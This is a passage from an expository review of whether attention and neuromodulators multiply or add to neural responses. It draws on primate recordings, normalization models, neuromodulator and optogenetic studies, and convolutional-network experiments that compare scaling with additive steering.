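The experiment can't separate attention to a location from attention to a feature, because the stripes and the blob differed in both place and kind. The monkeys also found the stripes harder, with 82–83% correct against 88–92% for color, and extra effort alone can raise firing. But the increases weren't larger in cells recorded when the stripes were relatively harder, and if anything there was a very weak trend the other way. Small eye movements could also have caused the increases, but they should matter most in V1, where receptive fields are tiny. McAdams and Maunsell therefore treat the 8% increase there as the most that eye movements could account for, and the increase in V4 was about three times as large.

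Treue and Martínez Trujillo (1999), in *Feature-based attention influences motion processing gain in macaque visual cortex*, found a similar effect in area MT, whose cells respond to motion in particular directions. Attention raised the cells' gain without narrowing their direction tuning, whether the monkey attended to a location or to a direction of motion. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2004), in *Feature-Based Attention Increases the Selectivity of Population Responses in Primate Visual Cortex*, showed that the gain depends on how closely the attended direction matches the cell's preferred direction. For example, attention to upward motion raises the gain of cells that prefer upward motion and lowers it in cells that prefer downward motion.

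This kind of scaling can make a population more selective. For example, three cells that prefer upward, sideways and downward motion might respond to upward motion at 40, 20 and 10 spikes per second. Gains of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 change these rates to 48, 20 and 8, which raises the ratio of highest to lowest from 4 to 6. Applying the same gain to all three cells would leave the ratio at 4.

In *Attention enhances stimulus representations in macaque visual cortex*, Daliri, Kozyrev and Treue (2016) tested whether attention also scales responses to a noisy stimulus. They recorded from 80 MT cells in two monkeys viewing clouds of moving dots. Two clouds lay side by side in the cell's receptive field. In the first, a varying percentage of the dots (the coherence) moved in the cell's preferred direction and the rest moved at random. The monkeys never had to attend to this cloud. The second moved steadily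 in the opposite direction. A matching pair of clouds appeared on the other side of the screen, and the monkey attended to the opposite-moving cloud either inside the receptive field or outside it.

The cells' maximum rate was 19% higher, and their rate at zero coherence 15% higher, when the monkey attended outside the receptive field than when it attended inside. Attention inside the receptive field went to motion in the direction to which the cell responds least, and it weakened the response by a similar factor at all coherences. Activity gain described the data best, followed by response gain and then by a shift of the curve along the coherence axis, but all three fit reasonably well and the differences were fairly small. Daliri and colleagues point out that such a gain can't remove noise from a stimulus, because it amplifies the response to the randomly moving dots along with the response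 to the coherently moving ones. This is the case in which noise enters before the gain and sensitivity stays the same.

### Evidence for addition

If attention adds a signal, the effect should be easiest to see before the stimulus arrives. According to McAdams and Maunsell, Luck and colleagues found in 1997 that attention raised the firing of V4 cells by an average of 3 spikes per second when there was no stimulus. McAdams and Maunsell looked for the same increase and found none. They note that the two groups used different tasks and that the cells in the 1997 study were far more active without a stimulus, firing at about 15 spikes per second.

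An increase of 3 on a baseline of 15 is 20%, so an activity gain of 1.2 would also explain it. Comparing cells with different baselines could tell the two explanations apart. A gain of 1.2 adds 4 spikes per second to a cell that fires at 20 and 1 to a cell that fires at 5, whereas a constant input would add the same amount to both. However, activity gain doesn't fit the cells that McAdams and Maunsell recorded. A gain of 1.26 on all firing would have raised the cells' median baseline from 3.6 to 4.5, but the baseline didn't change.

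The single-cell evidence for addition is better in V1. Sanayei, Herrero and colleagues (2015), in *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1*, recorded from 105 cells while two monkeys watched one of two dark bars for a small bright patch. On some trials, 20 more bars surrounded each of the two. In the 70 cells with clear tuning curves, attention raised both the height of the curve and its floor:

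| | Height, attention elsewhere | Height, attended | Floor, attention elsewhere | Floor, attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar alone | 21.3 | 26.7 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| Bar with surround | 22.3 | 23.0 | 12.3 | 14.2 |

The values are medians in spikes per second, with height measured from the floor. Pure addition would have raised only the floor, and response gain on a fixed baseline would mostly have raised the height. The top row looks more like gain and the bottom row more like addition, but the difference between the rows wasn't statistically significant.

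Sanayei and colleagues then fitted six models to each of the 105 cells, three in which attention multiplies and three in which it adds. An additive model fit best for 78 cells (74%), but the models were close. The best additive model explained 96.4% of the variance and its multiplicative counterpart 94.1%. None of the six models combined multiplication and addition, although the tuning curves suggest that attention did both.

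Human brain imaging points more consistently toward addition. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which indirectly reflect the activity of large numbers of cells at once. Hara, Pestilli and Gardner (2014), in *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations*, list four imaging studies in which attention raised the response by about the same amount at every contrast, from faint stimuli to strong ones.

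Recordings of spikes in people are rare, but they could show whether human cells behave differently from monkey cells. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity in Human Early Visual Cortex* (2016) reports recordings from two electrodes in one epilepsy patient. Firing increased when the patient mentally traced a curve that ran through the cells' receptive fields. The cells' tuning resembled that of monkey cells, so a difference between species is less likely to explain the imaging results.

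### How normalization changes the look of a gain

So far, this section has treated the gain as acting directly on a cell's firing rate. In *The Normalization Model of Attention*, Reynolds and Heeger (2009) assume that it acts instead on the input that drives the cell. They also assume that the cell's circuit then divides the result by the activity of a large pool of neighboring cells, an operation called divisive normalization. Researchers had introduced this operation in the early 1990s to explain why responses level off at high contrast and why a second stimulus often weakens the response to the first.

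Take a cell that responds to a grating of contrast c, where 0 is a blank screen and 1 is the strongest possible contrast. The grating drives the cell in proportion to c. It also drives the neighbors, whose pooled activity is also proportional to c. In suitable units,

response = c / (c + 0.2)

where the constant 0.2 keeps the denominator above zero on a blank screen. It is also the contrast at which the response reaches half its maximum, because 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. At high contrast the top and bottom of the fraction grow almost in step, so the response levels off.

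In this example, attention doubles the drive. If the monkey spreads its attention widely, the drive doubles for both the cell and the whole pool, and the response becomes 2c/(2c + 0.2). If the monkey attends to a spot so small that most of the pool lies outside it, only the numerator doubles, and the response becomes 2c/(c + 0.2).

| Contrast | Attention elsewhere: c/(c + 0.2) | Broad attention: 2c/(2c + 0.2) | Narrow attention: 2c/(c + 0.2) |
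|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.50 (+50%) | 0.67 (+100%) |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 (+9%) | 1.67 (+100%) |

With broad attention, the cell responds as if the contrast had doubled, which neuroscientists call contrast gain. This greatly increases the response to a faint grating but barely changes the response to a strong one, which has almost leveled off. With narrow attention, the response doubles at every contrast, which is called response gain. Both cases use a multiplier of 2 and differ only in how widely it is spread.

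The same multiplier can even look like an addition. Broad attention raises the response from 0.33 to 0.50 at a contrast of 0.1, and from 0.50 to 0.67 at a contrast of 0.2. Both increases are exactly one sixth, so an experimenter who tested only these two contrasts would conclude that attention adds a constant.

Pure response gain is a limiting case, because the attended cells themselves belong to the pool. Reynolds and Heeger therefore keep the gain in the denominator and add a term for the unattended surroundings. If the surroundings contribute 0.8c, attention raises the response from c/(c + 0.8c + 0.2) to 2c/(2c + 0.8c + 0.2). The increase is 58% at a contrast of 0.1 and 33% at a contrast of 1, both between the two patterns in the table.

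Reynolds and Heeger use the model to reconcile two experiments in V4. In one, from 2000, attention to small gratings had its largest effects at intermediate contrasts and only modest effects at high ones, which is roughly contrast gain. In the other, by Williford and Maunsell in 2006, the gratings filled the receptive field. Attention raised firing rates by about 80% at low contrast and 20% at high contrast. The model reproduces both patterns if the first experiment combined a small stimulus with broad attention and the second a larger stimulus with narrower attention.

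The stimuli did differ in size between the experiments, but Reynolds and Heeger are guessing that attention differed too. They suggest that the monkeys in the second experiment may have focused more narrowly because they had to move their eyes accurately to the target, whereas the others only had to release a lever. They also adjusted the model by hand to resemble the data, and had to add some baseline activity to match the responses at low contrast. As long as nobody measures how widely an animal spreads its attention, the model can fit almost any mixture of the two gains. However, it also predicts that the same cell should move from response gain to contrast gain as the stimulus shrinks and the attended area grows, which an experiment could disprove.

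Normalization also explains how a gain above 1 can reduce a cell's firing, as in the recordings by Daliri and colleagues. Suppose two stimuli of contrast 1 share a receptive field, and both add to the normalization pool but only the first drives the cell. Without attention, the response is 1/(1 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.45. If attention doubles the input from the first stimulus, the response rises to 2/(2 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.63. If attention doubles the input from the second instead, the response falls to 1/(1 + 2 + 0.2) = 0.31, because the second stimulus adds only to the pool. The coherence of the dots affects how strongly the first stimulus drives the cell but not how much it adds to the pool, so attention to the second stimulus lowers the response by the same percentage at every coherence.

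*A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* (Lee and Maunsell, 2009) goes further by having attention act only through normalization. In its simulation, switching attention between a preferred and a non-preferred stimulus in the same receptive field changed firing about six times as much as switching it to or away from a single preferred stimulus. Experimenters had often found such a difference. However, the model produces response gain and leaves spontaneous firing unchanged, while Lee and Maunsell say that studies more often report activity gain, especially for attention to a location.

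The V1 recordings are harder to reconcile with normalization. In 69 of the 105 cells that Sanayei and colleagues tested, the best model left attention out of the normalization. They also expected cells strongly suppressed by the surrounding bars to respond strongly to attention, since the same circuit would be responsible for both. Two of their four comparisons showed a moderate correlation of this kind, and the other two showed no significant correlation. V1 may work differently from V4 and MT. But the V1 experiment also used only one contrast, so it couldn't test the normalization model's explanation of how the effect of attention changes with contrast, which is where the model has done best.

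### A vertical shift made of gains

Hara and colleagues used the normalization model to explain why imaging and single-cell recordings disagree. Experimenters who record from one cell usually choose a stimulus that it responds to strongly. But a grating on a screen also activates many cells that respond best to another orientation or a slightly different location, and a brain scanner measures them all together.

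To see how far attention spreads, the researchers scanned five people as they compared the contrast of gratings in four parts of the screen, with a cue that showed where the relevant grating might be. In early visual cortex, the effect of the cue extended about 1.4 times as far as the effect of the grating's contrast. They put this ratio into the model and simulated a population of cells. Cells whose preferred location and orientation matched the grating showed response gain. Poorly matched cells showed contrast gain, because the grating drove them weakly while attention strengthened the pool that suppressed them. Attention raised the population's average response by about the same amount at every contrast.

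A made-up example with one cell of each kind shows how this can happen. The numbers are the increases that attention causes, in spikes per second:

| | No stimulus | Low contrast | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-matched cell | +3 | +4 | +6 |
| Poorly matched cell | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Average | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Neither cell receives a constant boost, but their average looks exactly as if it did.

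The column for no stimulus needs another assumption, because a gain can't raise a response of zero. Hara and colleagues gave every cell a small baseline input, as Reynolds and Heeger had done, and let attention multiply it along with the rest of the input. The simulated population average looked like contrast gain without this baseline, but with enough of it, the average looked like an additive offset over a wide range of attention spreads. They assumed the baseline to reproduce the raised firing in Luck's experiment and others. The simulation therefore shows that the imaging results are compatible with pure multiplication, but an input that attention adds would produce the same vertical shift.

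Williford and Maunsell's recordings offer some support. Hara and colleagues observe that the average response of all the V4 cells in those recordings also rose at every contrast, though individual cells showed a range of effects. The vertical shift therefore isn't limited to blood-oxygen measurements or to humans.

### What averages hide

Averages of single cells can also mislead. The median baseline in McAdams and Maunsell's V4 cells was the same with and without attention, but 24% of the cells changed their baseline significantly, about as many up as down. Adding 2 spikes per second in half the cells and subtracting 2 in the other half would leave the average unchanged. The 26% increase in height is also an average over cells that differed widely. Only 39 of the 197 well-tuned cells showed an individually significant change in height, and nearly all of these changes were increases.

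The gain also depends on when one measures it. In the V4 cells, attention made almost no difference when the stimulus appeared, even though the monkey already knew which stimulus to watch. Over the next half-second, the ratio of attended to unattended firing rose to about 1.5. The overall gain of roughly 1.3 is the average over that period. At any moment, the ratio was about the same for orientations near the preferred one and far from it, so the effect still looks multiplicative, but a fixed multiplier would imitate it poorly because the gain grows over time.

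*Brain-state mediated modulation of inter-laminar dependencies in visual cortex* (2024) notes that the increase in gain in V4 also varies with the cortical layer and the class of cell. A single figure for the gain in V4 averages over these differences. The paper's own recordings covered 337 cells at different depths in two monkeys.

Even a perfect recording of one cell doesn't reveal where the change began. McAdams and Maunsell discuss experiments in which the receptive fields of V4 cells appeared to shift toward the attended place, which a single gain on a V4 cell could not cause. They suggest that attention may scale the responses of cells at an earlier stage. If a V4 cell receives 10 units of input from the left half of its receptive field and 10 from the right, doubling the left input gives 20 and 10, and the cell responds more to the left. Multiplication in one area thus appears as a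 change of preference in the next. Similarly, if an earlier cell fires at a steady rate whatever the stimulus, scaling its output adds a constant to the input of every cell it excites. Some of the additive effects in V1 could have arisen this way.

### From firing rates to performance

People and animals perceive attended things better. In the experiment that Hara and colleagues analyzed, people could detect contrast differences 2.7 times smaller when the cue narrowed down the possible locations than when it pointed to all four. McAdams and Maunsell point out that stronger responses usually have a better signal-to-noise ratio, which might explain such improvements. But attention changes many things in the brain at once, and a recording shows only that firing and performance changed together.

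Studies usually analyze only the trials on which the monkey answered correctly, which makes the link between gain and performance harder to examine. McAdams and Maunsell did this, so we can't tell from their data whether the gain was smaller when the monkey made a mistake, as one would expect if the gain were responsible for success. Even a smaller gain on those trials would have other possible explanations, since a distracted monkey may have both a lower gain and a worse memory of the first picture.

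*Attention to visual motion suppresses neuronal and behavioral sensitivity in nearby feature space* (2022) reports a closer match between cells and behavior. Attention to one direction of motion made both the cells and the people tested less sensitive to similar directions. General alertness could more easily explain an overall increase in firing and accuracy than a match this specific. But the researchers recorded the cells in monkeys and tested behavior in a separate experiment with people, so the match can't show that the change in the cells caused the change in behavior.

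Better performance also wouldn't show whether attention multiplies cells' firing or adds to it. Hara and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which later stages of the brain give more weight to larger responses. A location whose cells fire more therefore has more influence on the decision, whether attention scaled their firing or added to it. To find out whether a gain improves perception, a researcher has to change the gain directly, with drugs or stimulation in a living brain or by editing a simulated one, and measure the effect on behavior.

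## How neuromodulators and stimulation change neural gain

The brain can change the gain of many neurons at once by releasing neuromodulators, chemicals such as noradrenaline, acetylcholine and serotonin. Noradrenaline reaches the cortex from the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 50,000 cells in an adult human, whose fibers reach almost every brain region. These cells are too few to control each cortical neuron separately, but they can make neurons throughout the brain respond more steeply to the input they already receive.

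A standard model neuron shows how this works. Its firing rate, as a fraction of its maximum, is

rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−gx))

where x is the neuron's total input and g its gain. The curve is S-shaped, and g sets how steep it is.

| Input x | Gain 1 | Gain 2 | Gain 1, with 1 added to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Doubling the gain g raises the rate of the well-driven neuron and lowers the rate of the poorly driven one, although both received the same neuromodulator. Their responses differ because their inputs x differ, and the neuromodulator sets only g. Adding 1 to every input instead raises all three rates.

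This gain multiplies the input before the nonlinearity, not the firing rate. If an experimenter plotted the rates at gain 2 against those at gain 1, the three points would lie on a line with slope 1.65 and intercept −0.32. Using the straight-line test, the experimenter would therefore infer a multiplication combined with a subtraction, even though only g changed.

### Noradrenaline and perceptual switches

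In 1990, Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen used this kind of gain in a simulated network, and a small increase roughly halved the network's misses. In 2005, Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen proposed a broader theory of the locus coeruleus, in which short bursts of activity raise gain when a decision requires it, while a high steady level of activity makes an animal distractible. Both accounts assume that noradrenaline acts multiplicatively, and neither bases this on a measured change in the slope of a cortical neuron's response curve.

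Wainstein, Whyte and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling*, combined the same assumption with recordings of 35 people who watched line drawings change in 15 equal steps from one object into another, such as a shark into a plane. At every picture, people pressed one of two buttons to show which object they saw. The researchers used pupil width as an indirect sign of locus coeruleus activity. Pupils began to widen about three pictures before people switched buttons and were widest at the switch. In the 84% of trials on which people switched within two pictures of the usual point, pupils were also wider when the switch came earlier.

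Zhang, Marshev and Brascamp (2025) point out in *The pupil response to perceptual switches* that pupils also widen in response to any event that matters for the task, including a switch that people have to report. Wainstein and colleagues reply that their participants pressed a button at every picture, so pressing alone can't explain the peak. They suggest that pupils track uncertainty about the task, and they don't expect the effect when the picture is irrelevant to the task.

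To test whether gain could cause earlier switches, they trained 50 recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Each network had 32 excitatory and 8 inhibitory units and received two numbers as evidence for the two objects. Over one simulated second, the evidence moved steadily from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the network had to report which number was larger. With the gain fixed at 1, the networks were right 97% of the time. They then set the gain of all units to values between 0.5 and 1.5 without retraining, and higher gain made the networks switch earlier.

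Next they let the gain depend on the network's own uncertainty:

τ dg/dt = 1 − g + γH

Here H is the entropy of the network's answer, which is highest when both objects seem equally likely. γ sets how strongly uncertainty raises the gain, and τ sets how quickly the gain changes. When the network is certain, H is near 0 and the gain returns to 1. When it is fully undecided, H is ln 2, or 0.69, so with γ = 0.9 the gain moves toward 1.62. A larger γ also made the network switch earlier, and the gain rose and fell much as pupil size had.

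The speed-up came from inhibition. Each network had developed two groups of excitatory units, one for each object, and inhibitory units that suppressed one group or the other. Higher gain made the inhibitory units suppress the dominant group sooner. When the researchers removed the units that inhibited the dominant group, switches came much later. Removing the units that inhibited the other group delayed switches only a little but also eliminated the effect of gain.

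The correct time to switch is halfway through, so higher gain helps a network that lags behind the evidence but makes one that is already on time switch too early. Wainstein and colleagues changed only gain, and extra input to the right inhibitory units might have caused an equally early switch.

The researchers tested two predictions from the simulation on brain scans of 17 other people doing a slower version of the task. They reduced the scans to a few patterns of activity across the brain and followed the one most closely tied to switching. As predicted, it changed fastest at the switch. Large changes also became more likely around that time, which the researchers describe as a flattening of the brain's "energy landscape". They define energy as ln(1/p), where p is the probability of a change, so rare changes have high energy. These results fit the gain hypothesis but are only weak evidence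 for it over other explanations, because the scans don't measure gain and a sudden change in perception would probably come with a sudden change in brain activity whatever caused it.

### Acetylcholine and serotonin

In 2008 Herrero and colleagues studied how acetylcholine affects attention in monkeys trained to detect a change in brightness at one place on a screen and ignore a change at another. *Attention*, a 2009 review, reports that releasing acetylcholine next to neurons in V1 increased the effect of attention on their firing. This effect depended on muscarinic receptors, one of the two main types that respond to acetylcholine. Blocking the other type, nicotinic receptors, lowered the neurons' overall gain but didn't systematically change the effect of attention.

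The nicotinic result looks multiplicative, while the muscarinic one could be multiplicative or additive. Suppose attention raises a neuron's rate from 20 to 24 spikes per second without extra acetylcholine and from 20 to 28 with it. Acetylcholine may have increased attention's gain from 1.2 to 1.4, or it may have doubled the number of spikes per second that attention adds, from 4 to 8. One would need the neuron's responses to several stimuli to tell which.

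The muscarinic effect may also be limited to V1. *Cholinergic manipulations affect sensory responses but not attentional enhancement in macaque MT* (2021) tested scopolamine, a drug that blocks muscarinic receptors, in the motion area MT. Even at the highest dose, the drug changed firing rates but not the effect of attention, whereas it had reduced that effect in V1. Attention usually has larger effects at later stages of the visual system, so a reduction should have been easier to find in MT.

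In *Separable gain control of ongoing and evoked activity in the visual cortex*, Azimi, Barzan and colleagues (2020) measured more directly whether serotonin scales neural activity or shifts it by a fixed amount. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells respond to light, to switch on serotonin cells in the brainstem of mice, and recorded from the visual cortex. Both spontaneous activity and responses to gratings fell, and straight-line fits showed that both reductions were divisive, meaning a gain below 1.

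Serotonin reduced the visual response and spontaneous activity through different receptors. It normally cut the visual response by about 40%. When the researchers blocked 5-HT2A receptors, serotonin cut the response by less than 20%, but spontaneous activity still fell. When they blocked 5-HT1A receptors, spontaneous activity no longer fell, but the visual response still did.

Scaling down spontaneous activity can look like subtracting a constant from the total response. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second spontaneously, and a grating adds 40 at high contrast and 4 at low contrast. Halving only the spontaneous part lowers the totals from 50 and 14 to 45 and 9, a loss of 5 at both contrasts. Similarly, in anesthetized mice, the loss of spontaneous activity accounted for most of the reduction at low contrast. Azimi and colleagues had to rescale the visual part and add the spontaneous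 part to recover the original contrast curve, so the overall effect was both multiplicative and additive. In awake mice, rescaling alone was almost enough, so the effect was mainly multiplicative.

In *Serotonin Decreases the Gain of Visual Responses in Awake Macaque V1*, Seillier, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) also found that serotonin reduced visual responses mainly multiplicatively, with no systematic change in the neurons' selectivity. But serotonin did not change spontaneous activity in their monkeys. This discrepancy could reflect the species or the method, since Seillier and colleagues applied serotonin locally, while Azimi and colleagues activated the cells that supply it to much of the brain.

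### Gain produced by added input

A neuron's slope can also change without a neuromodulator. In *Gain Modulation from Background Synaptic Input*, Chance, Abbott and Reyes (2002) used slices of rat cortex, in which neurons receive little input from their neighbors. A computer supplied the missing background by simulating 7,000 excitatory and 3,000 inhibitory input pulses per second, whose effects roughly canceled on average. The researchers then injected steady currents of different strengths and measured the firing rate at each.

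Excitation alone shifts a neuron's curve of firing rate against current to the left, and inhibition alone shifts it to the right. Increasing background excitation and inhibition together made the curve flatter. In one neuron, the slope fell from 34.4 spikes per second per nanoampere without background input to 25.2 with the normal amount, 17.5 with double and 12.7 with triple. The slope decreased consistently in 15 of the 18 neurons tested.

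Chance and colleagues separated two effects of background input. It opens channels in the neuron's membrane, so more of the injected current leaks out. This leak alone shifted the curve of firing rate against injected current to the right without changing its slope. Background input also makes the voltage fluctuate. At low firing rates, the voltage spends much of its time just below the threshold, where a small fluctuation can trigger a spike. At high rates, it rises through the threshold so quickly that fluctuations have little effect. Fluctuations alone therefore raised low rates more than high ones.

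Suppose a neuron fires at 10, 30 and 50 spikes per second in response to three different currents. If fluctuations add 15, 10 and 5, the rates become 25, 40 and 55. If the leak then subtracts 17.5 from each, they become 7.5, 22.5 and 37.5. Together, the uneven addition and constant subtraction multiply each original rate by exactly 0.75, which is a pure change in gain.

The added excitation and inhibition must cancel correctly, however. When excitation in a model neuron increased too much relative to inhibition, the old and new firing-rate curves crossed at about 35 spikes per second instead of meeting at zero. The model also needed large voltage fluctuations. With a standard deviation of 5 millivolts, gain changed over the whole range up to 200 spikes per second, but with 2 millivolts the effect faded above about 50. If the brain uses this mechanism for attention, it must reduce background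 input to raise a neuron's gain.

The effect on gain also depends on where input reaches the neuron. In *The role of gain neuromodulation in layer-5 pyramidal neurons*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Whyte and colleagues (2025) simulated large cortical cells with a long branch that collects input far from the cell body. Extra excitation of this branch made the cell fire in bursts and steepened its response to input at the cell body. Inhibiting the branch lowered the gain, while inhibiting the cell body raised the firing threshold.

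Adding input to one brain area can also have an effect that resembles a gain change in another. In *Selective gating of visual signals by microstimulation of frontal cortex*, Moore and Armstrong (2003) passed weak currents through the frontal eye fields of two monkeys while recording from V4. A strong current at a given site makes the eyes jump to a particular place. They used about half the current needed for a jump and chose sites whose jumps would land either inside or outside the V4 neuron's receptive field.

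Stimulating a matching site raised one neuron's rate by 22.1 spikes per second when the screen showed its preferred stimulus, by 12.3 when it showed a non-preferred stimulus and by 1.9 when it showed no stimulus. Only the first increase was statistically significant for this neuron, but the neurons as a group showed the same pattern. The average increase was largest when there was also a distracting stimulus elsewhere, at 10.4 spikes per second, or more than 20% of the response to a preferred stimulus. Stimulating a site that matched the distractor instead lowered firing by 5.1 spikes per second, as expected under divisive normalization.

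These results fit a gain better than a constant addition to the firing rate. They don't rule out an addition to the neuron's input, because a steepening input-output curve can make such an addition look like a gain. The monkeys in this experiment only had to keep their eyes still. Premereur, Janssen and Vanduffel (2013), in *FEF-microstimulation causes task-dependent modulation of occipital fMRI activity*, later scanned two monkeys and found that the effect of stimulation on visual cortex also depended on the task.

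### Inhibitory cells that divide or subtract

*Somatostatin-Expressing Inhibitory Interneurons in Cortical Circuits*, a 2016 review, describes a disagreement among three groups that used optogenetics in 2012 to study which inhibitory cells control gain in the mouse visual cortex. Two groups (Atallah and colleagues, and Wilson and colleagues) found that changing the activity of parvalbumin cells, a common class of inhibitory neuron, scaled the responses of nearby excitatory neurons up or down without changing their orientation tuning. The third group (Seung-Hee Lee and colleagues) found that parvalbumin cells subtracted from the responses and narrowed the tuning.

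The review attributes the conflict largely to Lee's group activating the cells more strongly. If a neuron's responses to five orientations are 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 spikes per second, halving them gives 5, 10, 20, 10 and 5, and the tuning curve keeps its shape. Subtracting 15 gives 0, 5, 25, 5 and 0, because a firing rate can't be negative, so the neuron responds to only three orientations. Neuroscientists call this the iceberg effect because only the part of the curve above the threshold remains visible.

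Later experiments suggest that the type of inhibitory cell doesn't determine whether its effect is subtractive or divisive. *Response-dependent dynamics of cell-specific inhibition in cortical networks in vivo* (El-Boustani and Sur, 2014) reports that somatostatin cells, another class of inhibitory neuron, had a subtractive effect with small stimuli, when they responded later than the neurons they inhibit, and a divisive effect with large stimuli, when they responded at the same time. *Laminar-specific control of response gain and orientation-tuning by parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory interneurons* (Vafaei, Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that in marmoset monkeys the effect of parvalbumin cells on gain and tuning depends on the cortical layer. *Divisive Inhibition Prevails During Simultaneous Optogenetic Activation of All Interneuron Subtypes* (Ingram, King and Crowder, 2019) reports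 that activating all classes of inhibitory cell together in mice had a consistently divisive effect.

### Patterns that a network can't easily produce

Any of these interventions could push a group of neurons into a pattern of activity that it doesn't normally produce. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) measured how hard it is for an animal to produce such patterns by itself. They recorded 85 to 91 signals from the motor cortex of each of two monkeys, which moved a cursor with their brain activity. The activity of neurons that share connections tends to rise and fall together, so most of the coordinated variation in these signals fitted into a space of about 10 dimensions, which the researchers call the intrinsic manifold.

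Sadtler and colleagues then changed how brain activity moved the cursor. In some sessions a monkey could regain control by using its usual activity patterns for new movements, while in others it needed patterns outside the manifold. They made sure that both kinds of change were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes in individual neurons' tuning. The monkeys regained good control within hours when they could use familiar patterns, but mostly failed when they needed unfamiliar ones. When the original mapping returned, they briefly made mistakes after learning a new use for familiar patterns. They made no such mistakes after the sessions that required unfamiliar patterns, which suggests that they had learned little in those sessions.

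Quanta Magazine (2018) reported on a follow-up in which monkeys learned by reusing existing activity patterns, though other patterns may still be possible. Sadtler and colleagues tested learning over hours and suggested that several days of practice might expand or turn the manifold. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) models how a circuit could recover by tracking the manifold as it changes.

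Sadtler and colleagues changed the link between brain activity and the cursor, and the monkeys produced the activity themselves, so the experiment did not compare gain with added input. Either operation can keep activity on the manifold or move it off, depending on the manifold and on which neurons are changed. If two neurons always fire at equal rates, (20, 20) is on the manifold and (30, 20) is not. A gain of 1.5 on both neurons gives (30, 30), which is on the manifold, but the same gain on only the first gives (30, 20). Adding 10 to both rates or only to the first gives the same two results. If the two rates normally add up to 40 instead, even a gain applied to both neurons moves activity off the manifold, since (30, 30) adds up to 60.

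### Side effects and excessive gain

A neuromodulator changes several properties of many kinds of cell, whereas an engineer who multiplies the output of an attention head by 1.5 changes one number. *Gain control of sensory input across polysynaptic circuitries in mouse visual cortex* (2024) found that activating only the 5-HT2A serotonin receptor raised firing in some neurons and lowered it in others, and that the division seen in the whole network was the net result. According to *Evolution in Neuromodulation* (2018), acetylcholine likewise strengthened some visual responses in cats and weakened others. In the model by Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, the bursts that come with high gain also speed up changes in the connections between neurons. A neuromodulator could therefore leave lasting changes, while a multiplier applied as a language model runs has no effect once the engineer removes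 it.

Too much gain also does harm. Herrero's monkeys behaved as if they had trouble shifting attention away from the location represented by the neurons that had received acetylcholine. Wainstein and colleagues examined excessive gain in their networks by holding the input constant for ten simulated seconds. The networks settled quickly at every gain tested when the evidence clearly favored one object, but when the evidence was evenly balanced and the gain was 1.5, the units alternated between active and silent. Brief instability of this kind helps a network abandon an outdated answer, but if the gain stays high while the evidence is ambiguous, the network may never settle on a new one.

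## Simulated vision networks that tried both

In a simulated network, researchers can scale the signals of a set of neurons, then add to those signals instead, and compare how well the network sees while keeping the pictures and connections the same. This is hard to do in a living brain. Wainstein and colleagues varied only the gain of their recurrent networks, but a few studies of networks that recognize pictures have tried both operations.

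Most of these studies use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter detects one pattern, such as an edge, and its responses at every position form a feature map. The next layer's filters detect patterns in these maps. Each unit in a map outputs zero when its total input is negative.

### The same pattern, scaled or added

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that other researchers had trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, one for each of 20 categories such as toasters, artichokes and football helmets. They trained each classifier on 35 ordinary photographs of its category and 35 of other things, then tested it on harder pictures, which were either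 two photographs laid over each other or four small photographs in a grid. The classifiers were right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid pictures and 55.6% of the time on the grids. Guessing would give 50% on both.

To make the network look for toasters, Lindsay and Miller first measured how much each feature map prefers them. They took the map's average response to toasters, subtracted its average response to all the pictures, and divided by the standard deviation. If a map averages 12 for toasters and 10 overall, with a standard deviation of 5, its tuning value f is 0.4. They then changed every unit in the map by one of two rules:

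scaling: output = (1 + βf) × [input]₊

adding: output = [input + μβf]₊

Here []₊ turns negative numbers into zero, β sets the strength, and μ is the average activity of the layer. With β = 0.5 and μ = 10, the example map gets a gain of 1.2 or an addition of 2:

| Input to the unit | Unchanged | Gain of 1.2 | Adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

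Adding the same amount to the whole map creates some evidence for a toaster even in parts of the picture where the filter found none.

The additive rule closely resembles a difference-of-means steering vector, since f is the average for one category minus the average for all categories, in standard deviations. The scaling rule uses the same numbers as gains, so the comparison keeps the network, layer and pattern of change constant.

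Scaling at the last convolutional layer improved accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid pictures and 22.8 on the grids, to about 83% and 78%. These are best cases, because Lindsay and Miller picked the most successful strength for each category. The improvement depended on choosing the right maps. Scaling all maps by the same factor did not explain it, and reversing the sign of every tuning value made the classifiers worse.

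Lindsay and Miller found that scaling generally worked better than adding, especially if it could lower the activity of maps that don't prefer the object as well as raise the activity of those that do. Lindsay (2015) ran an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Feature-Based Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, on a smaller network with seven layers where she could apply either rule. She compared the rules separately for each category and layer, and scaling usually worked better, whether or not the change could also lower activity. Scaling at the fifth layer gave the largest average improvement from changing one layer, 12.5 points on the grids. Adding at the seventh layer reduced accuracy on average.

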